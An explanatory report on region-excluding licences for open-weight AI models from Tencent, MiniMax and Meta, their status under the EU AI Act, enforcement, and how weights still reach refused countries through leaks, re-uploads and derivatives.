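Tencent's licence for HunyuanDiT, an image model from May 2024, granted worldwide rights (reproduced in Tencent's *Usage and Legal Notices*, 2025). By December 2024 the company had changed its terms. The licence for its video model HunyuanVideo, quoted in Arunderan's *Hunyuan License*, did not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. The licences for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, which makes three-dimensional objects, and the image model HunyuanImage 3.0 contain the same exclusion (Tencent, 2025).

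In the HunyuanImage licence, Tencent (2025) defines the "Territory" as the whole world except the EU, the UK and South Korea, and grants rights to use, copy, change and share the model only there. It also bars people from using or displaying the model's outputs outside the Territory. A Tokyo design studio may generate a poster with the model, but it breaks the licence if it hangs the poster in Paris. The same limits apply to derivative models, including models trained on HunyuanImage's outputs to imitate it.

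On 3 August 2026 MiniMax released the weights of H3, a model that generates video clips of up to 15 seconds. The benchmarking site Artificial Analysis ranked it first for video editing and second for generating video from text, according to the Korean news report *中 미니맥스, 최신 영상 AI 모델 'H3' 韓·美·EU 사용 제한* (박, 2026). H3's public licence allows people in most countries to download, change and share it. Shinku's *People in the United States of America can't use this model* quotes the licence's definition of "Excluded Territories", which covers the EU, the UK and South Korea, as Tencent's does, and also the United States. People in those places have to apply for a separate licence.

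H3's licence restricts outputs too. Atlas Cloud, which sells access to hosted models, quotes a clause much like Tencent's and concludes that a video generated on a server in Frankfurt would be unauthorised. Under the same clause, a studio in Singapore would break the licence if it showed a video made with H3 to viewers in Germany.

MiniMax applies the clause to only some of its models. M3, from June 2026, accepts text, images and video but produces only text, and its licence excludes no region. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M3* lists the model for deployment worldwide. EconoTimes' *MiniMax H3-Image License Restricts Use Across Four Markets* (2026) reports that the licence for H3-Image, an image model from 10 November, has the same four exclusions as H3's.

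### Meta's test is where the user is based

Meta withholds its multimodal Llama models from people domiciled in the EU and from companies whose principal place of business is there. The restriction began with Llama 3.2 and continues in Llama 4. It does not depend on where the files are or where the model runs.

Meta explains the consequences in four answers to developers' questions. Suppose Sofia lives in Madrid and works for a Canadian company. She may use Llama 4 in her job, because the company holds the licence. She is not allowed to use it for a project of her own, but she may use somebody else's app that contains it. Her employer may have an office of developers in Madrid working with the model, and may sell the resulting product throughout the EU.

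If a German manufacturer owns the Canadian company, the Canadian subsidiary may still use the model. The German parent is not allowed to help develop or distribute anything with it, but it could presumably buy the finished product like any other European customer.

Tencent's clause depends on where the use takes place, so the two licences can give opposite answers:

| Situation | Llama 4 | HunyuanImage 3.0 |
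|---|---|---|
| Sofia uses the model in Madrid for her Canadian employer | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Her employer sells an app containing the model in Germany | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Sofia runs the model on her own laptop while on holiday in Tokyo | Not allowed | Allowed |
| A Madrid company runs the model on a server in Oregon | Not allowed | Unclear, since the server is in the Territory but the users are not |

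Under Meta's version, American and Asian companies can build products for European customers with models that their European competitors may not use.

### What an exclusion does under the AI Act

The AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

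A provider must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is legally presumed to be one of these models.

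These duties apply to companies anywhere in the world once they supply a model commercially on the EU market, even free of charge. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading a model to a public site for direct download in the EU counts as supplying it, and the developer is the provider, not the site.

A developer may supply a model outside the EU to a firm that builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. According to the European Commission (2025), the developer is still the model's provider unless it has excluded distribution and use of the model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into products intended for the EU. With such an exclusion, the firm becomes the provider instead.

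Suppose a Singapore firm ignores Tencent's clause, builds HunyuanVideo into an editing app and sells the app in Germany. The firm would become the model's provider without doing any training, so it would have to summarise training data it has never seen and document a training process that Tencent ran. Normally a firm becomes the provider of somebody else's model only by changing it substantially, and the Commission's rough guide is extra training that uses more than a third of the original computing power. A Berlin firm that downloaded the files itself would probably be in the same position as the Singapore firm, although the Commission's example concerns a firm that obtained the model outside the EU.

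Tencent's and MiniMax's clauses seem clear enough to pass this test, because they prohibit all use and distribution in the EU. Meta's clause probably fails, because Meta tells companies outside the EU that they may sell products containing its multimodal models to European customers, which is one of the things a developer must exclude. On that reading, Meta becomes the provider as soon as such a product goes on sale in the EU. Its clause would then stop European developers from using the models, but Meta would still be subject to the Act.

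Tencent and MiniMax publish their model files on Hugging Face, where people in the EU can download them, but their licences forbid people in the EU from using them. The European Commission could treat the upload itself as supplying the model in the EU. Its guidelines do not settle whether the licence or the working download link counts for more. A developer that also turned on Hugging Face's block for EU IP addresses would have a stronger claim that it is not supplying the model there.

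If an exclusion failed to keep a developer outside the Act, the developer could be worse off than one with an ordinary open-source licence. The Act excuses providers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation and appointing an EU representative, unless the model is among the most capable. To qualify, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and share the model. It may verify users for safety reasons, but the Commission says such checks must not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. A licence that grants Europeans no rights is therefore unlikely to qualify. Tencent's licence would not qualify even without its exclusion, because it requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to get separate permission.

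The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission says they will guide its enforcement. On 2 August 2026, the day before MiniMax released H3, the Commission gained the power to fine providers. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, so Meta would still have time to bring Llama 4 into compliance. A hobbyist in Lyon who makes videos at home would not become a provider, since the duties concern commercial supply.

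### Stated and inferred reasons

MiniMax's *Q&A About License* attributes the exclusion of the United States to a copyright lawsuit by Hollywood studios, and that of the EU, the UK and South Korea to unsettled rules on AI-generated video, including rules on people's likenesses, copyright and content safety. MiniMax still sells API access to H3 everywhere, because it can run safeguards on its own servers but not on other people's computers.

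The explanation for the United States is convincing. Disney, NBCUniversal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in September 2025 over Hailuo AI, its hosted video generator, according to Axios' *Disney, NBCU, WBD sue Chinese AI firm MiniMax* (2025). In May 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that the studios had plausibly alleged infringement both in training the system and in the videos it produced. They had also plausibly alleged that MiniMax encouraged users to infringe by advertising Hailuo with the studios' characters.

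Releasing the weights could make that position worse. MiniMax can program its own servers to refuse requests for Darth Vader, but an American running H3 at home could remove any such filter. The exclusion at least lets MiniMax argue that it never authorised Americans to run the model. Other releases are consistent with this explanation. MiniMax released M3, which cannot draw characters, without the clause while the suit was pending. Tencent, which is not a defendant, does not exclude the United States.

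The clause will not keep MiniMax out of American courts in this case. The judge found jurisdiction because the company had applied to register MINIMAX as a US trademark.

MiniMax's stated reason for excluding the other regions is harder to accept. The AI Act also applies to M3, and MiniMax's *Transparency* page links to a summary of M3's training content for customers who want to use the model in the EU. So MiniMax can meet at least one of the Act's general duties when it chooses to. It presumably treats H3 differently because H3 generates video and images, for which rules on likenesses matter far more than they do for text. MiniMax may also be reluctant to publish a summary of H3's training content because it might help film companies show that MiniMax had used their work, though the company has not mentioned this concern.

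MiniMax may also have a commercial motive, since people without the free weights can pay for its API. But it also offers them a licence, and a user called ryanlee-dev wrote in the discussion below the company's answers that applicants would get access automatically. This was probably Ryan Lee, whom CBINEWS's *由于版权问题，MiniMax H3被迫取消欧美地区开源* (2026) identifies as MiniMax's head of developer relations. Automatic approval makes it less likely that MiniMax is trying to force people to use the API. It is also hard to reconcile with the company's statement that it reviews each deployment and confirms the safeguards before granting a licence. MiniMax may mainly want a record of who has promised to comply.

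China's proposed export controls do not explain the clause. They came two months after H3, and Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that MiniMax can continue its business abroad.

Outsiders can infer Tencent's reasons only from the timing. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, after Tencent had released HunyuanDiT with worldwide rights and before it released HunyuanVideo without them. This timing fits the exclusion of the EU well, but fits the exclusion of the UK and South Korea less well. The UK had no general AI law at the time, and South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, three weeks after the HunyuanVideo licence. Tencent could have been anticipating the Korean law, which took effect in January 2026.

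Data protection is another possible reason, because the EU, the UK and South Korea all have strict laws on personal data, and developers train image models on many pictures of people. But Japan and Brazil also have such laws, and Tencent does not exclude them.

When Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold multimodal models from the EU, it blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. A month earlier, at the request of Ireland's data-protection regulator, it had paused plans to train AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts, so data protection was probably part of the reason. It may not be the whole reason, because Meta does not exclude the UK, which kept most of the EU's data-protection rules after Brexit. The EU's AI Act, which does not apply in the UK, may be another reason. Meta has since refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models,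 according to PPC Land. The refusal is evidence of Meta's attitude to the Act, but it came after Meta wrote the clause excluding the EU.

### Who could sue an excluded user?

People in an excluded region can often still download the files from the official page. The European Open Source AI Index's *HunyuanVideo* (2026) lists HunyuanVideo 1.5's weights as available on Hugging Face, and MiniMax offers H3-Image's files there too. One commenter on H3 wrote that nothing stopped people in the excluded countries from downloading it, and that only companies would comply. CBINEWS reported that some users could no longer download H3 normally, but did not explain why.

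A developer could sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement. The contract claim is strongest against a company that accepted the licence and then broke it, such as the Singapore firm selling its app in Germany. It is weaker against someone in Paris, because Tencent states at the top of its licence that the agreement does not apply in the EU, and so could hardly argue that this person had agreed to it.

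Tencent would instead have to claim copyright infringement, arguing that the Parisian had copied the weights without permission. That claim could also fail, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. Copyright normally requires a human author, and training software calculates the weights.

A model's outputs are even harder to control. Tencent bars licensees from displaying them outside the territory its licence covers, but says it claims no rights in them. Tencent might have a contract claim against a Tokyo studio that used the model to make a poster and hung it in Paris, but probably not against a French magazine that printed a photograph of the poster.

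Even a successful claim might achieve little. Tencent gives the weights away, so it would struggle to show a financial loss, whereas MiniMax could point to the API fees a user had avoided. Tencent's licence also requires disputes to go to the courts of Hong Kong, whose judgments would have little effect on a student in Seoul unless a Korean court agreed to enforce them. If a licensee breaks the terms, Tencent can end the licence and demand that the licensee delete the model.

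There seems to be no public case in which Tencent, MiniMax or Meta has sued anyone for breaking a territorial clause. The closest thing to enforcement is a rumour that a YouTuber took down a video made with HunyuanVideo because of the licence. Arunderan, who lives in the EU, had heard the rumour and had found the model available by default in ComfyUI, a program for running image and video models. Arunderan asked ComfyUI's makers whether it was safe to post videos made with the model.

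Other parties have stronger claims than the developer. A film studio could sue a user in Berlin over a video that copied its characters, whatever the licence said. The European Commission could fine a firm that had become the provider and ignored its duties. An established company has reason to worry about both, even if it expects Tencent never to enforce the licence. Tencent also requires licensees to cover its costs if a third party brings a claim over their use of the model, so a company that accepts the licence takes on some of Tencent's legal risk.

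### The open-source objection

Critics say developers should not advertise models as open if their licences exclude whole countries. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open source, rejects licences that discriminate against people or groups. According to the European Open Source AI Index, the OSI has not approved Tencent's Hunyuan licence. Tencent nevertheless introduced Hunyuan 3D 2.0 saying it was pleased to support the open source community.

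In its published answers about the H3 licence, MiniMax says it released H3 to most of the world at once because waiting for every country to settle its rules could have taken a long time. It describes the exclusion of the four regions as "not yet", promises to keep reviewing it and invites people there to apply for a licence.

This is a fair defence of releasing H3 early, since a partial release helps people elsewhere and takes nothing from those it excludes. But one user, commenting below the answers, objected that MiniMax had promoted H3 heavily as an open model without making the exclusions clear before launch. The user argued that a model is hardly open when much of its intended audience has no legal right to run it, and asked when the exclusions would end. ryanlee-dev replied only that applicants would get access automatically. MiniMax has given no date, and three months later it applied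 the same exclusion to H3-Image.

Meta avoids part of the objection by describing Llama's terms as a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protection against misuse. Preventing misuse explains the rules on harmful uses, but it does not explain why Llama 4's terms treat a developer in Madrid differently from one in Toronto.

Applying to MiniMax may not help individuals much either, because its form requires the full legal name of the applicant's company. One user asked what a hobbyist without a company should enter.

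## How do the weights reach refused countries anyway?

People in countries that a developer refuses can still get its weights. They can lie on the access form, ask an approved user for the files, or download a copy or derivative model posted by someone else. The best-documented cases come from China. In 2024, researchers at two Chinese military institutes reported fine-tuning a Llama model, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published two models built on Llama. Both cases show that the weights reached China, but not that anyone deceived Meta. They are less informative about Iran, where more platforms block users' connections.

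### Five routes round a form

| Route | What it gets past | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| False declaration | The country menu and the name check | The developer, by checking the connection or asking for identity documents |
| Approved intermediary | Every check on the applicant | The intermediary or their employer |
| Re-upload without a form | The developer's form | The person who posted it, or the platform that hosts it |
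| Copy on a platform in the user's own country | The form and any block by a foreign platform | The domestic platform or its government |
| Derivative model | The form, and any search for exact copies of the original | The derivative's developer, or the platform that hosts it |

A false declaration is the only one of these routes that brings the refused person to the developer's page, so the developer has some chance of noticing. Meta might have caught the refused Iranian who registered again under another country if that person's connection still appeared to come from Iran. Asking for a passport would catch more false answers, but the developer would have to store identity documents from everyone who wanted a free file, and some honest applicants would give up.

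An intermediary can answer every question truthfully, get approved, and then pass the files to someone in a refused country. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that Chinese and American AI scientists collaborate too much for China to be excluded from new developments. He was talking about AI research in general, but people working on a shared project can also easily pass weights to each other.

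Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* similarly argues that thieves and intermediaries could get round controls on open models, as they already do with controls on chips. Weights are probably harder to contain than chips. A smuggler has to obtain and ship every chip, whereas an intermediary can download a model once and supply any number of people.

Re-uploads help people who are unwilling to lie on a form or ask a stranger for a favour. When the French student in *Systematic rejection for Llama models access* asked for advice, another forum user suggested searching Hugging Face for other copies of the weights. But Hugging Face's own country restrictions still apply to re-uploads.

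A copy on a domestic platform avoids that problem. This is especially useful in China, where the government has blocked Hugging Face. One person with a working foreign connection can fetch and upload the files, and everyone else can download them inside the country. An American developer can ask the platform to remove the copy, but the platform may refuse if the licence allows sharing. The local government could order the removal, but it has little interest in enforcing an American company's refusals and is more likely to remove a model for breaking its own rules on AI.

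Derivative models are the hardest to track. Just Security puts the number of models built on Llama at 100,000 or more. A platform can automatically find exact duplicates of a file, but the same search would miss a derivative because further training or compression changes the file's numbers. The new model may also have a different name and licence. Its developer could add their own access form, but has no obvious reason to refuse the same countries as Meta.

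### The LLaMA leak of 2023

The first version of LLaMA leaked within a week of its announcement, even though Meta was approving recipients case by case. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023 and invited applications from academic researchers, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories "around the world", so it was selecting people more by their work than by their country. On 3 March, someone posted the weights through BitTorrent, which transfers files directly between users' computers, and shared the link on the message board 4chan. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

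Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that it still believed in its release strategy. It is unclear whether the uploader lied to Meta, won approval honestly or got the files from someone else.

In June 2023, two US senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them. Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) considered the leak predictable, and Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023) called the vetting apparently minimal. Stricter vetting might have delayed the leak, but it would have had to be almost perfect to prevent one. If a developer approves *n* people, and each has an independent chance *p* of posting the weights publicly, the chance that at least one of them does so is

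1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose only one approved person in 10,000 would leak the weights. The chance of a leak is then about 10% with 1,000 approved people, 63% with 10,000 and over 99% with 50,000. If better vetting halved that rate, the chance with 50,000 would still be 92%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a form that works well against individuals can fail to keep the weights off the internet.

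Meta then tried to remove the copies. On 4 March, someone proposed that LLaMA's official code page link to copies on Hugging Face. Two days later Meta asked Hugging Face to take those copies down, and it did. Vice quotes a takedown notice that called one user's copy "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had shared the notice and warned users not to upload the weights. On 20 March, Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint about a program that downloaded LLaMA from another site. GitHub removed the program the next day.

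Meta's takedown requests worked where a company controlled the website and was willing to comply. They could not remove the weights from BitTorrent, which has no central copy to delete. The requests probably made LLaMA harder for casual users to find, but three months later Hawley and Blumenthal still described it as available to "anyone, anywhere in the world".

The LLaMA leak is good evidence that a vetted release can become public very quickly, but weaker evidence about country restrictions, because Meta had not announced any for that model. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed many commercial uses, which let far more people get the model legitimately.

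### ChatBIT

At least one research team with members in the Chinese military has used LLaMA's weights. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team collected about 100,000 military dialogue records from the internet and fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on them. The team designed the resulting model, ChatBIT, to answer questions about military intelligence from public sources.

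Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another LLaMA derivative. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. These measures compare an answer's wording with a reference answer's. A model can score well by using the expected phrases and still get an important fact wrong, so the results are weak evidence that ChatBIT would help an intelligence analyst.

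Reuters brought the work to wide attention in November 2024 with *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). The reporters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the researchers had not said whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train most such models. Meta had an interest in playing down the story, but it was reasonable to doubt that so little data could add much.

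How the team got the weights depends partly on which version it used. Pomfret and Pang identify the model as Llama 2 13B but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) also connects the model with Llama 2 but cites the research paper for the first version. Zhang and colleagues write only "LLaMA-13B", the usual name for the first version, and compare their model with one built on that version. The team therefore more likely used the first LLaMA.

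If so, the team may never have had to fill in Meta's form. Copies had been circulating for over a year when the paper came out in June 2024. Meta could also have approved any one of the six authors, who could then have shared the weights with the other five. Two worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Three were at the Beijing Institute of Technology, and one was at Minzu University, a civilian institution.

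Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of Meta's models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Her statement is about how the researchers used the model, not how they got it. Someone can download weights with permission and then break the terms, or use an unauthorised copy for something the terms would have allowed.

Cheung calls Meta's restrictions "paper tigers" because the company could not enforce them. The label is fair for the ban on military use, since Meta had no practical way to stop a laboratory in Beijing from running files it already had. But ChatBIT is weak evidence of how well Meta's later forms work, because its developers probably used a model that anyone could already find.

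### Other Chinese military papers and patents

ChatBIT is one of several Chinese military projects that mention Llama. Cheung describes research papers by engineers at two state-owned arms manufacturers. In *Artificial Eyes*, written for the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) examined patent applications and other records and concluded that the PLA and China's defence industry had "very likely" used models from Meta and others.

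The individual documents vary in how much they prove:

| Organisation | What it described | Evidence that it had the weights |
|---|---|---|
| AVIC, an aircraft manufacturer | Llama 2 choosing settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat | Moderate: researchers reported results, but may have used a hosted copy |
| NORINCO, an arms manufacturer under US sanctions | Llama 2 70B controlling simulated military forces | Moderate: researchers set out a training process, but may not have completed it |
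| National University of Defense Technology | Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B helping to process satellite images | Fairly weak: a patent application that names particular versions |
| Systems Engineering Institute, part of the Academy of Military Science | Language models, including Llama, summarising intelligence | Weak: a patent application that also names many other models |

AVIC's researchers reported that adding Llama 2 raised the simulated jammer's reward score by about 25% to 31%. They needed access to the model for this, but not necessarily its files, since a hosting company could have run it for them.

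The Systems Engineering Institute's patent application lists Llama alongside Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google DeepMind's Gopher, but nobody could download the last three. A model's name in a patent is therefore poor evidence, since applicants may list models to make an invention sound widely applicable. Haver warns that organisations that develop or sell such tools have a reason to exaggerate how well they work.

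By 2025 the Chinese military had good domestic models. Haver judges that the PLA "very likely" adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly early that year, and a Chinese defence contractor claimed to have supplied it with an intelligence tool based on a DeepSeek model. Haver does not identify which one. If it was one of the smaller models that DeepSeek had built on Llama, the PLA would have received weights derived from Meta's through a Chinese supplier, without filling in an American form.

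### DeepSeek's Llama-based models

DeepSeek's models are the clearest proof that recent Llama weights reached a Chinese company. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released its large reasoning model, R1, and six smaller models that it had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples prepared using R1. DeepInfra's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B* reproduces DeepSeek's statement that two of the six came from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

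The evidence that DeepSeek had the weights is stronger than the evidence from AVIC or any of the patents. DeepSeek trained the weights further and published the result, which it couldn't have done without them, whereas a company can mention a model in a paper without having its weights.

The model description for Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024) gives a release date of 6 December 2024. DeepSeek obtained the weights, trained them and published the new model within 45 days of that date, so any delay caused by Meta's form was shorter than that.

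None of this proves that DeepSeek got round the form. Meta may have approved some applicants in China, possibly including a DeepSeek employee who applied honestly. DeepSeek could also have used a re-upload that Meta's licence allowed. It named Llama as the source and put "Llama" in the titles of both models, which would be odd if it had wanted to hide how it got the files.

People Meta had refused, such as the applicant in Kazakhstan, could then get a descendant of Llama 3.1 from DeepSeek's page, where Meta does not review applicants. In *DeepSeek-R1 and exploring DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, the software developer Willison (2025) found that other people were already posting compressed versions on the day of release. He ran one on a home computer that day and a version of the larger model the next day. The files were about 8.5 and 34 gigabytes, so a traveller could carry either past any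 network block on an ordinary USB stick.

DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its smaller models also outperformed the ordinary instruction-following versions of the models they were built from at some tasks. A refused user who wanted help with mathematics or programming may therefore have lost nothing. But someone studying the original Llama's behaviour would have found a derivative much less useful, because DeepSeek's training had changed that behaviour.

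### Why many re-uploads are lawful

The licences for Llama 2 and later versions permit users to copy, modify and redistribute the models. A re-upload that follows the terms therefore does not infringe Meta's copyright, even if downloaders don't have to fill in an access form. In March 2023 Meta could call copies of the first LLaMA unauthorised because it had released that model only to selected researchers, but it would struggle to say the same about a properly labelled copy of Llama 3.1.

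Under the Llama 3.1 licence, anyone who shares the weights or a derivative must include a copy of the licence, keep Meta's copyright notice and display the words "Built with Llama". A derivative's name must begin with "Llama". Users must also follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which prohibits military applications, and obey the law, including trade controls. But the licence does not require people who share the weights to ask where a recipient lives or to have the recipient fill in a form like Meta's.

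DeepSeek's models show how easily these conditions can get lost. DeepSeek labelled its 70-billion-parameter Llama derivative with the MIT licence, which permits almost any use and has no terms specific to military applications. Willison doubted that this was compatible with Meta's terms. The names of DeepSeek's Llama derivatives, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, also don't begin with "Llama".

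Other companies labelled the smaller derivative differently. Unsloth AI's re-upload, *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, carries the Llama 3.1 licence instead of MIT. NVIDIA lists both licences and adds "Built with Llama". NVIDIA's approach is probably the safest, because DeepSeek can choose the licence for its own changes but cannot give away rights that Meta kept. Someone who downloads the model from DeepSeek and reads only the label could easily believe that Meta's conditions do not apply.

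A refused applicant may even have the right to use a re-upload. Meta grants the Llama 3.1 licence worldwide, and people can accept it by using the model, without Meta approving a form. So the French student could probably have lawfully used a properly labelled, re-uploaded copy of Llama 3.1, even though Meta had refused to supply the files.

Re-uploads do not remove every legal restriction. A re-upload of a multimodal Llama 4 model gives a student living in the EU no rights, because Meta's licence excludes people who live there. The SAM licence also excludes anyone targeted by trade controls, wherever they find the files. And an American who posts or sends a copy must still comply with US sanctions law, even with a licence from Meta.

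If a re-upload breaks the terms, Meta can ask the platform to remove it, as it did in 2023. Because it is unclear whether copyright protects weights, Meta may have to rely on the platform's cooperation. A request may also achieve little when the only violation is a missing notice, because the uploader can add the notice and post the same weights again.

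## How much does a download form reduce access?

A download form probably does little to keep a popular open-weight model out of a country, because one leaked copy can supply everyone there. It may still make some people give up, delay others and help the developer show that it tried to follow the law. No study seems to have isolated any of these effects for a downloadable model, so the evidence comes from arithmetic, indirect measurements and earlier attempts to screen downloads.

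### Four ways to measure success

People who ask whether a form works may have different outcomes in mind:

| Outcome | Question | When the form succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Does any copy reach the country? | Only if no copy gets in |
| Use | How many people there run the model? | If fewer people run it than would have done without the form |
| Delay | How long do people there wait for it? | If the wait is long enough to matter |
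| Due care | Did the developer take reasonable steps? | Even if copies get in anyway |

Suppose 10,000 people in a blocked country want a model. One of them gets the files from a friend abroad and posts them on a local website, 4,000 others download that copy within a month, and the rest give up. The form didn't keep the model out of the country, but it cut the number of users by about 60% and delayed those who did get it. The developer may also have done all that the law expects. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

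### The chance of an open copy

Whether a model leaks depends largely on how many people the developer approves. The formula from the LLaMA leak, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, gives the chance that at least one of *n* approved users posts a copy, where *p* is each user's chance of doing so. If *p* is 0.1%, the chance of a leak is about 63% with 1,000 users and over 99.99% with 10,000. To keep it down to 10% with 10,000 users, the developer would have to choose applicants of whom only about one in 95,000 would post a copy. No developer could select people that well from a form that asks for a name, a country and an employer.

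The formula treats users' decisions as independent, which is only partly true because colleagues often follow one policy. If the 10,000 users worked in 500 laboratories and everyone in a laboratory acted together, there would be only 500 independent decisions, and the chance of an open copy would fall to 39%. Users' decisions are also linked because they all respond to the same model. If there were a 50% chance that nobody thought a model worth sharing, and a 50% chance that each user had a *p* of 0.2%, the average would still be 0.1%, but the chance of an open copy with 10,000 users would be only about 50%.

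Differences between users raise the chance that at least one will post a copy. If one approved user is certain to post a copy, it doesn't matter how careful the other 9,999 are. Llama is closer to this case, because some organisations routinely post copies of new models to make them easier to run. *Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* (2024), a hosting company's page, dates a copy by the AI developer NousResearch to 24 July 2024, one day after Meta released the model.

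Developers can reduce the chance by having copies taken down. If *r* is the share of copies that disappear before anyone in the refused country finds them, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. With a *p* of 0.1%, it gives these results:

| Approved users | No takedowns | 90% of copies removed in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% |
| 100,000 | Practically 100% | Over 99.99% |

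Removing 90% of re-uploaded copies therefore helps about as much as approving 90% fewer people. Removing that many would be hard with Llama 3.1, because Meta's licence permits most re-uploads. The formula also leaves out private sharing, such as an approved user sending the files to a relative in Iran.

Because takedowns mainly hinder casual users, they probably do more to reduce use than to keep a model out altogether.

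### What download counts show

Copies without a request form are popular, but download counts don't show why people choose them. NousResearch's *Meta Llama 3 8B*, a copy that anyone can download, had 251,431 downloads in one month. Meta's own *Llama 3.1 8B*, a slightly newer model that requires a request form, had 1,566,554.

Comparing copies of the same model is more useful. In one snapshot of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's gated version had about 5.9 million downloads, while three copies from NousResearch and Unsloth AI had about 940,000 in total, or roughly one for every six downloads of the original. Most people who can pass Meta's form apparently still use the official page, but applicants Meta refuses have well-known alternatives.

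These counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Bots, automated software tests and repeated requests inflate them, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the popularity of open models. But a company that stores a model on its own servers may count as one download, however much it uses the model. Hugging Face's counts also leave out downloads from other platforms, such as ModelScope in China.

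The same report finds that Hugging Face's counts correlate strongly with the other available usage data, so they are a reasonable guide to worldwide trends. They are much less reliable for a country like China, where the government has blocked Hugging Face and people have good reason to download from a domestic site.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) corrects some of the problems with Hugging Face's download records, covering June 2020 to August 2025. It counts no more than one download per user per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads, leaving 851,000 models. Gated models accounted for only about 3.6% of downloads in 2025, while three groups that repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

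Among models created in the year to August 2025, a compressed copy of Llama 3.2 1B was the sixth most downloaded, while none of Meta's own Llama pages was in the top ten. A copy of Qwen2.5 0.5B in the same compressed format came eighth, although Alibaba lets anyone download the original. People probably chose both copies mainly because they were small and ready to run, so the Llama copy's ranking is not good evidence that people were avoiding Meta's form.

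Longpre and colleagues sorted downloads by the developer's country, not the downloader's, so their results can't show whether people in Iran or China rely on re-uploads more than people in Canada do.

### Evidence from scientific papers

The best measurement of how a country-based restriction affects use is a study of ChatGPT, which is available only through OpenAI's servers. OpenAI did not offer it in China, Russia or Iran, among other countries, and early users needed an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) tested whether scientists in the restricted countries used it less.

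Researchers trained a program to recognise the style of early ChatGPT, which overused words such as "delve", and ran it on the abstracts of preprints (papers that scientists post online before formal publication). They estimated that by August 2023, ChatGPT had helped write about 22% of abstracts from China and 11% from countries where OpenAI allowed access. The program wrongly flagged about 2% to 4% of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, but these errors were no more common overall in countries where OpenAI did not allow access.

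Bao and colleagues compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, because Chinese scientists may have wanted ChatGPT more for help writing in English. Over the full period, use was still 2.2 percentage points higher in the countries refused access.

This is strong evidence that OpenAI's refusal did not come close to eliminating use, but weaker evidence that it had no effect. Demand in Japan or South Korea is an imperfect guide to demand in China, and Chinese use might have been higher if OpenAI had allowed it. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that scientists may also be better than most people at finding workarounds.

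In the first weeks after ChatGPT's launch, from 30 November 2022 to 5 February 2023, biomedical scientists in refused and permitted countries used it at about the same rate. In fields such as computing and physics, estimated use was 2.1 points lower in refused countries. This difference could be due to chance or to a real delay while people found a way in. Sellers soon offered approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and proxy servers, which pass requests through a permitted country.

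OpenAI could check a user's location repeatedly, but a developer of open-weight models can check only once, before the download. A download form should therefore be easier to get around than OpenAI's block. However, fewer people may try, because running a downloaded model takes more skill and better hardware than using a chatbot.

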